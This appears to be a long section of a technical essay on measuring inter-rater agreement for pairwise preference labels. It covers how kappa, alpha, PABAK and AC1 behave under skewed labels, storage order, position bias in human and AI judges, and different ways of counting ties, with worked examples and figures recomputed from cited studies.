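Whether the defence applies to preference labels depends on what the raters are supposed to tell apart. Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996) argues in *The Meaning of Kappa* that, in general, the right chance-corrected measure for a two-by-two table depends on the observational setting. In a preference task, a rater has to tell two texts apart in every pair. A coin flip decides their order, so the better text is sometimes first and sometimes second, and two raters who agree on 80% of pairs have picked the same text far more often than they would by guessing. The position of the better text therefore provides the variation that Krippendorff requires, but model coding omits position from the file and records only which model won.

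A model-coded kappa therefore measures whether raters agree on which prompts the weaker model wins. The remedy Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed for the paradoxes, reporting agreement separately for each label, shows this. In the model-coded table, when one rater chooses X, the other also does so 75 times out of 85, or 88%. When one chooses Y, the other does so five times out of 15, or 33%. Raters whose choices were unrelated would match on Y 15% of the time. The increase from 15% to 33%, divided by the largest possible increase, from 15% to 100%, is 0.22, which equals kappa. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) treats agreement on a particular label as needing its own statistic, since summary coefficients can give only a broad picture.

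Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) report a similar check in *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, a marketing company's study of why AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic fail to recommend certain brands. The study sorted failures into three categories, and the two providers' failures fell into the same category in 95.1% of cases. Expected chance agreement was 93.0%, and kappa was 0.29. In the 450 cases where at least one provider's failure fell outside the most common category, the providers agreed only 14.9% of the time. Agreement is lower in this subset partly because the filter keeps every disagreement and drops most of the agreements. The same filter applied to the model-coded table would keep 25 pairs, with 20% agreement.

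A developer who wants to send some prompts to a cheaper model needs to know which ones, so agreement about the weaker model's wins matters. Someone collecting labels to train a reward model needs to know whether raters prefer the same text. The judge that always picks X illustrates the difference. With random storage order, its position-coded kappa against rater 2 is about 0.70 and its model-coded kappa is zero. Both are correct, because the judge usually picks the response the rater prefers but can't identify the exceptions. Neither kappa shows that the judge relies on length. Detecting that requires pairs in which the longer response is worse.

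### Lopsided results in practice

The prevalence effect arose in *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), which studies how people informally test language models on tasks from their own work. AI judges compared pairs of models on coding problems from the point of view of four imagined users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the final label named the winning model or a tie. A note to the agreement results warns that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one model wins most items. The third column below is calculated from the second.

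| Models compared | Raw agreement | 2 × raw agreement − 1 | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 3 4B | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The two Qwen models were fairly evenly matched, and the kappa for their comparison is close to 2p_o − 1. (It can be slightly higher because ties are a third label and the figures are averages over pairs of judges.) The judges agreed 21 percentage points less often on this comparison than on the one between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, but the two kappas differ by only 0.08. A reader who saw only the kappas would barely notice that the Qwen comparison was much harder to judge consistently.

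Kappa also depends on which comparisons researchers pool. Suppose the model-coded table is combined with a second set of 100 pairs in which the raters agree just as often, but Y wins as heavily as X did before. Each set has a kappa of 0.22, but the combined set has even marginals and a kappa of 0.60. This can happen in data like those of Itzhak and colleagues, where, on the original prompts, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B in 1% of comparisons for an intermediate learner and 91% for an advanced developer.

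*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) deliberately reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa. The paper's benchmark tests whether AI judges still notice real differences in quality after being told to ignore citations and similar decoration. To validate the benchmark, two graduate students labelled sets of pairs that the researchers had built so that most pairs in a set had the same correct label. Zhao and colleagues expected kappa to collapse on such sets, citing the 1990 work on the paradox.

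The precaution was unnecessary for their most important set, which has 100 pairs where both responses give the right answer but one omits a step of the supporting evidence. Both annotators preferred the complete response on 91 pairs, and they also agreed on the other nine. Kappa is 1 whenever raters agree on every item and use more than one label, however skewed the labels are.

In another set, the omission may hide a low kappa. The annotators checked 200 pairs that were supposed to be equivalent. They agreed on 92% and both chose "equivalent" on 183. The reported AC1 is 0.92 and the reported PABAK is 0.84, but that PABAK comes from the two-label formula. The annotators had four labels, for which Gwet's general version gives 0.89. If one of the two chose "equivalent" in each disagreement, kappa would be about 0.1 or less. Krippendorff's argument applies fully to this set, because "equivalent"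 means the same thing on every pair and an annotator who clicked it without reading would produce much the same agreement.

The same paper has the best answer to that worry. The two annotators also labelled 200 pairs with graded differences in quality, including the 100 with missing evidence. They agreed on 98% of the 200, and their labels were split almost evenly between ties and preferences for the complete or more specific response. Kappa on those pairs would be about 0.96, which is good evidence that the annotators were reading.

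Mixing easy and hard cases in this way follows the advice in *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a university teaching note, to balance positive and negative cases when planning a reliability study. But Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that nonrandom sampling can substantially bias the estimated agreement. To balance a model-coded file, a researcher would have to seek out prompts on which the weaker model wins, so the sample would no longer resemble the prompts users send. Randomising the storage order balances a position-coded file without adding or dropping pairs.

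## Position bias in the raters

Storing responses in random order balances the labels in a file, but it doesn't correct a rater's bias toward whichever response appears first. How this bias affects agreement depends on the order in which each rater saw the pair.

In a shared-order design, every rater sees the two responses in the same order. This happens whenever a researcher builds one file of pairs and sends it to several AI judges. In an independent-order design, the software shuffles each pair separately for each rater and maps each choice back to the response chosen. If one rater saw the longer answer first, another saw it second, and both chose it, they count as agreeing.

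If two raters both tend to choose the first response, that habit creates agreement when they see the responses in the same order. When the order is set independently for each rater, the habit pulls them towards the same response on half the pairs and towards different responses on the other half, so it acts as noise.

### Raters who ignore the responses

Suppose two raters independently choose the first response 80% of the time without reading either one. If they see the pairs in the same order, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. That is within the range of published agreement rates listed in *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026): 60% for music, 63% for helpful and harmless chatbot responses, and 73–77% for summaries.

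Each rater chooses A 80% of the time, so p_e is also 0.68 and kappa is 0. Chance correction is useful here because the raters' raw agreement looks normal even though neither has read the responses. PABAK and AC1, which resist the prevalence effect, stay well above zero in this case, at 0.36 and 0.53.

The correction works only if the labels record the order that the raters saw. Suppose the software shows both raters the same order but stores the responses in a separately randomized order. The raters still agree on 68% of pairs, but each rater's stored labels are now split about evenly between A and B. Chance agreement falls to one half and kappa rises to 0.36. Recording which model the rater preferred, instead of its position, has the same effect if each model appears first equally often.

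When the two raters see the responses in independent orders, they agree on half the pairs once the software has mapped their choices back to the responses. Kappa is again 0, and this time raw agreement is also at the level expected from guessing.

### Habit on only some pairs

Real raters usually read the responses and fall back on habit when they can't decide. Suppose that in half the pairs one response is clearly better and both raters choose it. In the other half, they choose the first response 80% of the time, as before. Display order is random, so half of the clearly better responses appear first.

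With a shared order, the raters agree on all the clear pairs and 68% of the others, so p_o = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.84. Each rater's overall share of As is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, so p_e = 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545 and

κ = (0.84 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.65

When the order of the two responses is randomized independently for each rater, the raters agree on only half of the unclear pairs. Raw agreement is then 0.75 and expected chance agreement (p_e) is 0.50, so kappa is 0.50, which equals the share of pairs on which the raters knew the answer.

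The shared-order kappa is too high because the formula estimates how raters guess from their choices on all pairs. The raters choose the first response on 80% of the pairs where they guess, but on 65% of pairs overall. The formula uses the 65%, so it calculates the agreement from guessing as 0.545 when the true figure is 0.68.

If s is the share of clear pairs and d is the distance of the habit from one half (here 0.3), the shared-order result is

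κ = s · [1 + 4d²(1 − s)] / [1 − 4d²(1 − s)²]

This exceeds s whenever the raters guess on some pairs but not all. The table holds the 80% habit fixed and varies the share of clear pairs.

| Clear pairs | Shared order: raw agreement | Shared order: 2p_o − 1 | Shared order: kappa | Independent orders: raw agreement | Independent orders: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
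| 25% | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When half the pairs are clear, fixing p_e at one half gives a chance-corrected agreement of 0.68, which is 0.18 too high. Estimating p_e from the marginals removes only 0.03 of that excess. This correction removes all of the excess when raters never read the pairs, but almost none of it when they read them most of the time.

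Raters with opposite position biases agree less often when they see the responses in the same order than when their orders are independent. If the second rater instead favours the second response on 80% of the unclear pairs, shared-order agreement drops to 0.66 and Cohen's kappa to 0.38, compared with a kappa of 0.50 for independent orders.

Giving each rater an independent response order doesn't isolate their tastes either. Both raters might slightly prefer the same response on an unclear pair but still choose by position, and so disagree when they see different orders. The kappa of 0.50 correctly describes agreement between the labels, which is what matters to someone training a reward model on them, but it understates how similar the raters' tastes are.

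### Three AI judges and the people they are compared with

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) reports how three AI judges labelled 27,734 pairs from existing human preference datasets, with one response in each pair randomly assigned to be A. All three judges favoured the second response, which GPT-5.1 chose 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. The judges agreed with each other on about 82% of pairs and with people on about 70%.

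The judges saw the responses in the same order, but the people had made their choices before the responses were randomly assigned to positions A and B. The judges' shared position bias therefore raises their agreement with each other and adds noise to their agreement with people. The random assignment also explains why people "preferred" B almost exactly half the time, so that figure doesn't show that they were free of position bias.

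The effect on the first figure is probably small. If each judge's position bias always pulls in one direction, it can raise agreement between two judges by at most the smaller of their leans. For GPT-5.1 and Claude, that limit is 3.1 percentage points, about a quarter of the gap, so most of the gap must have other sources. Wedgwood and colleagues don't attribute the gap to position.

AI judges share errors. On 1,133 RewardBench pairs, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Shuffling the display order would remove only the errors that come from position.

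### Judging each pair in both orders

A swap test measures position bias directly. The judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, and the researcher checks whether it chooses the same response. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls a change of preferred response a position flip, which some protocols count as a tie. The flip rate is the share of pairs with a position flip, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses "flip rate" to mean the instability of verdicts over repeated trials.

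The other common measure is |P(A wins) − 0.5|, where P(A wins) is the share of verdicts that favor the response shown first when each pair is judged in both orders. Each response in a pair is shown first once, so a judge that ignores position and never declares a tie scores zero.

The two measures can differ considerably. Let f₁ be the share of pairs on which a judge chooses the first response in both orders, and f₂ the share on which it chooses the second in both. Without ties,

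flip rate = f₁ + f₂

|P(A wins) − 0.5| = |f₁ − f₂| / 2

A rater from the half-clear example has f₁ = 0.32 and f₂ = 0.02, which gives a flip rate of 0.34 and a bias of 0.15. If that rater tossed a fair coin on the unclear pairs instead, the flip rate would still be 0.25, but the bias would be zero. The flip rate therefore includes instability unrelated to position. Habits that favour the first response on some pairs and the second on others can cancel out in the bias measure.

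The formulas also show how much a fixed order can distort agreement with people. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), an AI judge agreed with people 63.03% of the time when the response they had chosen came first and 69.30% when it came second. Averaged over both orders, agreement is 66.2%, and the judge chose the second response about 53% of the time. Choosing the second response just three points more often than an even split therefore changes measured agreement by six points, depending on where the human-chosen responses are placed.

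Published flip rates vary widely. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot responses containing advertisements, eight judges failed the swap test 31% of the time on average, and the best failed 24% of the time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B. Choosing by fair coin toss would produce flips on half the pairs, so 76% suggests a strong preference for one position. A judge that ignored the responses and chose one position 86% of the time would have about the same flip rate.

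Position bias also differs in direction between raters. Across 27 runs in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), judges chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time. Position decided a median of 40% of items, close to the half assumed in the worked example. The bias may not even be stable within a model. GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another on the same day, with the same material.

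### Why repeated runs miss the bias

Norman and colleagues ran swap tests and a test-retest check, in which each judge evaluated the same items three to five times. They set the temperature to 0, where a language model nearly always gives its most likely output, and measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha. Five of their 17 judges appear below.

| Judge | Test-retest alpha, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
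|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 0.127 | 0.380 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

Qwen 3 8B is the most repeatable judge in the study and also has the largest position bias. Norman and colleagues call this combination the consistency-bias paradox, but it is expected when alpha compares runs that show the responses in the same order. A bias toward the first response affects both runs equally, so the verdicts match, observed disagreement is close to zero, and alpha is close to 1. More reruns in the same order can't reveal the bias.

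A chance-corrected coefficient can reveal position bias if the second run swaps the responses and the researcher maps the choices back. On JudgeBench, swapping the responses changed Qwen's verdict on 36.7% of pairs. If p_e is one half and there are no ties, the kappa between the two orders is 2 × 0.633 − 1 = 0.27, compared with a test-retest alpha of 0.979 on the same benchmark.

Minimax M2.7, by contrast, has almost no net lean toward either position, but its verdict changes on 18% of MT-Bench pairs when the two responses are swapped. Its test-retest alpha is the lowest of the 17 raters, so many of those verdicts might have changed even without a swap.

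The values in the position-bias column may be unreliable. If every verdict named a winner, the bias could be at most half the flip rate, but for Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash it is slightly larger than the whole flip rate. Ties are the most likely reason, since MT-Bench allows them. A judge with no position bias that declares a tie on a fifth of pairs would choose the first response in only 40% of its verdicts and have a measured bias of 0.10. The flip rates are safer evidence, and they support the finding more strongly for Qwen, which has the highest rate on MT-Bench, than for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose rate is not far above the mean.

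Across all 17 judges, the mean flip rate rises from 0.099 on MT-Bench to 0.173 on JudgeBench, where judges must find the objectively correct answer to problems in areas such as math and coding. This fits the idea that judges rely on position when they can't tell which response is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, found that GPT-4's position bias could almost disappear when one model was much better than the other.

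The pattern has exceptions. Four of the 17 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, flipped less often on JudgeBench. In machine translation, *FiRE* (2026) found that AI judges kept their verdicts only about two thirds of the time when the order was swapped, with no systematic difference between easy and hard examples.

### Position bias in people

People can have a much stronger position bias than most AI judges. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 programmers through an extension that shows two code completions, one above the other. The software randomised their order, yet users chose the top one 86% of the time.

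Users may have favored the top completion partly because Tab accepts it, while the bottom one takes Shift+Tab. Chi and colleagues doubt that users pressed Tab automatically, since users took a median of six seconds to choose the top completion and nine to choose the bottom one. The formulas above give f₁ − f₂ = 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, so at least 72% of the votes would have gone to the top completion whichever order the two completions appeared in, assuming the same users would still have voted.

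Random order prevents this habit from favouring any one model, but it leaves most of the votes with no information about quality. A statistical model can separate the effect of position from that of quality without anyone judging a pair twice. The Bradley-Terry model estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, and *DIAL* (2026) cites work from 1977 that adds a term for order. A constant term would serve as the order term in the regression behind the Copilot Arena ranking, but Chi and colleagues fitted the regression without one, which tends to make the models look more evenly matched than they are.

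Broukhim and colleagues found a weaker bias in the opposite direction. Their participants read or heard two chatbot responses, one after the other, and rated each from 1 to 100. The second response gained an estimated 2.6 points, which is small compared with the average gap between the two ratings when participants named a winner (28 points for audio and 42 for text).

The study varied which response came first, but it computed nominal alpha from the raw A, B and tie labels without mapping them back to the responses. Alpha was 0.010 for audio and 0.031 for text. Two raters who preferred the same response but saw the pair in opposite orders gave opposite labels. If half of all rater pairs share an order, and raters prefer the same response 80% of the time, their labels match on 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of items, so the real agreement cancels out.

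Broukhim and colleagues give this explanation with their results, although their discussion also cites the bias towards the second response as a cause. The cancellation is a sufficient explanation by itself. The numerical ratings apply to the responses rather than their positions, and their alpha was 0.315 for audio and 0.228 for text.

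## Ties as a third label

Reversing the order in which two responses are stored swaps the labels A and B but leaves a tie unchanged. The share of ties in a file therefore reflects the raters and the responses, which makes chance correction easier to justify for ties than for A and B. However, the nominal forms of kappa and alpha treat A, B and tie as three unrelated categories, so a disagreement between A and a tie counts as heavily as one between A and B.

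### What a tie can mean

A rater may call a tie because both responses are good, because both are bad, or because the better one is hard to identify. Findeis and colleagues note that some datasets, including Chatbot Arena's, have separate labels for "both good" and "both bad". If a dataset has only one tie label, two raters who choose it count as agreeing even if one liked both responses and the other liked neither.

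In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to compare human and machine translations of Chinese news. To check that the raters were paying attention, they scrambled most of the words in one of the two translations in some pairs. Raters failed to prefer the intact translation in six of 168 such cases. All six verdicts were ties, which Läubli and colleagues interpret as "equally bad".

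Other ties come from scoring rules. One rule records a tie when an AI judge changes its pick after the two responses swap places, even though the judge named a winner both times. Majority voting can also create ties. When Läubli and colleagues asked which translation of a single sentence was more accurate, ties made up 9% of individual verdicts but 32% of majority verdicts, and most of the extra ties must have come from split votes.

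*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) derives some ties from error penalties. Translators marked errors, each error carried a penalty, and two translations tied if their total penalties were equal, even if the errors were different.

The prompt given to an AI judge also affects how often it declares a tie. Zhao and colleagues varied how strictly their prompts told judges to ignore citations. On the 100 pairs with missing evidence, GPT-5.5 chose the complete response every time under the mildest prompt. Under the strictest prompt, which required ties and served as a stress test, it did so 2% of the time. It still almost never chose the worse response, because nearly all of its correct choices had become ties.

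Zhao and colleagues interpret a tie according to the kind of pair. A tie is the right answer when the two responses have the same content, and a reasonable expression of doubt when people can't tell them apart either. When people reliably see a difference, a tie means the judge has lost that information. Agreement statistics count all three kinds of tie as the same label.

### One table, several scores

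Suppose rater 1 chooses A on 40 pairs, chooses B on 40 and calls 20 ties. Rater 2 never calls a tie and chooses A and B 50 times each. They agree on all 80 pairs that rater 1 does not call ties.

| | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Rater 1: B | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Rater 1: Tie | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

With tie as a third label, raw agreement is 0.80. Chance agreement is p_e = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40, so κ = (0.80 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.67. Fleiss' kappa and alpha are both 0.66.

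If the 20 ties are dropped, the raters agree on all 80 remaining pairs and kappa is 1. A compromise is to give half credit when one rater calls a tie and the other picks a response. Raw agreement is then 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.90, which is also the expected agreement if rater 1 broke each tie with a coin flip.

| Treatment of ties | Pairs counted | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
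| Third label | 100 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Half credit | 100 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Dropped | 80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The same 200 labels can count as "substantial" or "almost perfect" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale, depending on the convention for handling ties. Readers cannot interpret a kappa for data with ties unless the paper names the convention it used.

The third-label version also barely distinguishes a tie from a contradiction. In the earlier balanced table, two raters agreed on 80 pairs and chose opposite responses on the other 20, for a kappa of 0.60. Here the raters never choose opposite responses, and kappa is only 0.07 higher. Even that small gain comes entirely from a lower p_e, since the formula gives no credit for a near miss. (A graded scale would put the tie between A and B, and a weighted statistic could use that order.)

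Dropping ties has the opposite fault, because it rewards a rater for avoiding decisions. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 picked a winner in only about one comparison in fifty on the pairs with missing evidence, but dropping its ties would make it look close to perfect on those pairs.

Adding a tie label doesn't remove kappa's dependence on storage order either. If the file stored the preferred response first in all 80 decided pairs, rater 1 would have 80 As and rater 2 would have 90. Chance agreement would rise to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and kappa would fall from 0.67 to 0.29, with the same 20 ties as before.

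Giving ties half credit works for win rates as well as for agreement. Läubli and colleagues dropped ties when they tested whether raters preferred the human translations, and they report that counting each tie as half a win would not have changed their significance levels. The treatment of ties matters more for agreement, because a tie can turn a match into a mismatch.

### Chance agreement in translation rankings

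Researchers in machine translation faced this problem years before AI judges existed. The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), later a conference, has run an annual competition between translation systems since 2006. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) describes an early round with an extensive human evaluation across eight language pairs. According to Läubli and colleagues, it found that raters agreed more often when they ranked translations than when they scored each one on a five-point scale. *Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2012) reports a manual evaluation of 103 systems.

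Ranking became the workshop's main form of human evaluation. In Lopez's (2012) description, raters saw a source sentence with up to five translations and ranked the translations from best to worst, with ties allowed. A ranking of five translations contains ten pairwise comparisons, each with three possible outcomes: the first is better, the second is better, or they tie.

The organisers at first set chance agreement at one third, which is correct for raters who choose each of the three outcomes equally often. It is too low for any other mix. If raters call ties on a share t of comparisons and divide the rest evenly between the two translations, then

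p_e = t² + (1 − t)²/2

This expression has a minimum of 1/3, at t = 1/3, and equals 1/2 when there are no ties. Under the fixed baseline of 1/3, two raters who flip coins and never call a tie would therefore get a kappa of (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.25 instead of zero.

*A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) criticised the workshop's treatment of ties, as well as annotator bias, according to the bibliography *Manual Metrics*. Later rounds of the workshop estimated p_e from the observed labels instead. By 2016 the estimate used all pairwise ratings from all raters, and Läubli and colleagues adopted it for their study.

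Their raters judged either whole documents or single sentences. Some judged adequacy (which translation better expresses the meaning of the source) and others judged fluency (which is better English). The published kappas match the formula above to within rounding, so the chance term in this study depends only on the share of ties. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts and agreement rates.

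| Condition | Ties | Raw agreement | Reported kappa | p_e from the tie share | Kappa if p_e = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, fluency | 29% | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Documents, adequacy | 11% | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Sentences, fluency | 17% | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Sentences, adequacy | 9% | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

For whole documents, the fluency raters' kappa is 0.19 higher than the adequacy raters'. With a fixed baseline of one third, the difference would be 0.09, so about half of the reported difference comes from the chance term, because the fluency raters chose ties more often. For single sentences, the adequacy raters agreed five percentage points more often than the fluency raters, but the chance term removes most of that advantage, leaving their kappas only 0.01 apart.

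For raters who guess, the estimated baseline is better than a fixed baseline of one third because it reflects how often they use each label. But it assumes that undecided raters choose labels in the same proportions as everyone else. The tie option lets undecided raters avoid guessing. If they use it whenever they are unsure, few of their matching choices of A or B are due to luck, and p_e is too high for that part of the table.

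Raters may also differ in how large a difference in quality they need before naming a winner. Among the adequacy raters who judged documents, rater E made 50 comparisons and called no ties, choosing the machine translation 26 times and the human translation 24 times. Rater F called 15 ties and chose the machine translation 10 times and the human translation 25 times. With those totals, they could agree on at most 34 of the 50 documents, however similar their judgments of quality. Cohen's kappa for the pair could not exceed 0.51, which is in the middle of Landis and Koch's "moderate" range.

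Läubli and colleagues point out the difference between E and F, and attribute the higher agreement on document fluency to a more uniform use of ties. They also mention the high quality of the machine translations and the lack of guidelines on how serious each kind of error is. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the raters rarely missed a scrambled translation.

### Exact match and kappa on MT-Bench

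The same confusion between disagreement and ties affects the largest "kappa deflation" that Norman and colleagues report, on MT-Bench. This set has 2,391 comparisons in which the human verdict can be A, B or tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge by kappa, had an exact match of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Across the judges, exact match exceeded kappa by about 34 to 41 percentage points. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate between responses.

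Chance correction alone can't produce a gap that large. With two balanced labels, an exact match of 0.849 converts to 2 × 0.849 − 1 = 0.70. The paper uses a baseline of about one third for MT-Bench, which gives (0.849 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333) = 0.77. Both are far above 0.511.

The two published figures appear to cover different pairs. The paper states that exact match excludes every pair the human called a tie. It doesn't say outright that kappa includes those pairs, but it describes the MT-Bench labels as balanced among A, B and tie, and a chance baseline of one third makes sense only if ties count as a label. If kappa does include them, a judge's choice of either response on a pair the human called a tie counts as a disagreement in kappa but has no effect on exact match.

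The size of this effect can be calculated from the paper's description. If each label makes up a third of the human verdicts, p_e is exactly one third however often the judge calls ties, as long as the judge splits its other verdicts evenly between A and B. A kappa of 0.511 then implies a three-label raw agreement of 0.333 + 0.511 × 0.667 = 0.67. About 17 points of the 34-point gap come from adding the human ties, and about 16 come from correcting for chance.

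The table repeats the calculation for four judges. Only exact match and kappa come from the paper.

| Judge | Exact match, human ties excluded | Exact match corrected with p_e = 1/3 | Reported kappa | Implied agreement, ties included | Implied share of human ties the judge also called |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.77 | 0.511 | 0.67 | 32% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.845 | 0.77 | 0.486 | 0.66 | 28% |
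| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.843 | 0.76 | 0.440 | 0.63 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.788 | 0.68 | 0.376 | 0.58 | 18% |

The last column is sensitive to the assumed share of ties. If ties made up a quarter of the human labels instead of a third, Gemini would have matched only about a fifth of those ties.

The other two benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench, support this explanation. Their answer keys should contain no ties, and kappa is close to 2 × exact match − 1 for all 21 judges. It is lower by at most 0.09 on JudgeBench and about 0.04 on RewardBench. On MT-Bench, the difference is between 0.19 and 0.25 for every judge.

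Norman and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to a balanced label distribution, which they argue raises chance agreement and so widens the gap on MT-Bench. But three balanced labels produce a chance agreement of one third, lower than the one half that RewardBench has after its order is randomised. At the same exact match, chance correction should therefore open a smaller gap on MT-Bench. Instead, Gemini's gap on MT-Bench was twice as large as Mixtral 8x22B's on RewardBench, which was 17 points at an exact match of 0.852.

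Including ties also changes how the judges rank. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 differ by 0.002 in exact match, but they rank third and thirteenth by kappa. The two judges matched people's preferences about equally often when people had one, but DeepSeek agreed with people on more of the ties, according to the figures above.

The paper is right that exact match doesn't measure what a judge does on pairs that people consider equal, so a judge that never calls a tie isn't penalized. That may be acceptable when developers use the judge to rank models, since arbitrary choices on equal pairs should roughly cancel out if the judge has no bias toward one model. It is a problem when they use the judge to find out whether two models differ at all. However, the judge was right on 85% of the pairs where people had a preference, so a kappa of 0.511 doesn't mean that its choices on those pairs are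 only "moderately" reliable.

### Separating the tie from the direction

A single coefficient for three labels combines agreement on whether one response is better with agreement on which one is better. Song and colleagues found an alpha of 0.24 when translators only picked the better of two English-to-German translations or called them about the same. Alpha rose to 0.36 when the translators marked the errors in both translations side by side. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes the decision clearer, which is plausible. But the two alphas don't show whether the translators agreed more about which translation was better, about which pairs tied, or both.

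The alternative is to measure agreement on each decision separately. In the worked table, the three-label kappa of 0.67 combines two decisions on which agreement differs sharply. The first is whether to call a tie. The raters agree on this for 80% of pairs, but kappa is 0 because rater 2 never calls a tie. The second is which response to choose when neither rater calls a tie, and kappa is 1 for that decision.

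Findeis and colleagues used this two-part design to check the labels in their study of personality traits. Two of them labelled 101 comparisons from Chatbot Arena for ten traits, without seeing the AI annotator's choices. For each trait, they first decided whether it was relevant to the comparison and, if so, which response showed more of it. "Not relevant" therefore serves as the tie label. The table shows five of the ten traits.

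| Trait | Relevant or not: raw agreement | Relevant or not: kappa | Which response: raw agreement | Which response: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concise | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| More structured formatting | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| More confident statements | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| More factually correct | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| More polite | 0.78 | 0.09 | 1.00 | undefined |

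The annotators often disagreed about whether two responses differed in conciseness, but when both saw a difference, they nearly always agreed on which response was more concise. A single moderate coefficient would have hidden this pattern, and someone trying to improve the labels would not have known that the instructions needed a clearer threshold for relevance.

Chance correction is useful for the relevance decision because "relevant" means the same thing on every pair. The annotators agreed more often on whether politeness was relevant than on whether conciseness was (0.78 against 0.68), but politeness had the lower kappa because the agreement expected by chance was about 0.76. Findeis and colleagues caution against comparing these kappas across traits because of the prevalence effect.

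Kappa adds little to the observed agreement, p_o, for the direction decision. For conciseness and formatting, it equals 2p_o − 1, as expected when the chosen responses are split almost evenly between the two positions. For politeness, all of the chosen responses happened to be in the same position, so kappa is undefined even though the annotators agreed every time.

The same separation clarifies the results of Zhao and colleagues. Their second-strictest prompt told judges to put correctness first. Of the 100 pairs with missing evidence, human annotators had labeled nine as ties, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled 42 and DeepSeek V4-Flash labeled 33. Only five of each judge's ties matched a human tie, and about four of Claude's would have matched if it had placed its 42 ties at random. Treating the tie decision as a yes-or-no label gives kappas of 0.06 for Claude and 0.11 for DeepSeek, which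 correctly reflect that the extra ties have almost no relation to the pairs people found equal.

The rule for declaring a tie can also change agreement about relevance without affecting agreement about direction. Findeis and colleagues compared a single vote from Gemini 2.5 Flash with a version that took several votes and marked a trait as not relevant unless the votes were unanimous. For conciseness, requiring unanimity lowered agreement with people about relevance from 0.59 to 0.42, while agreement about direction stayed at about 0.95.

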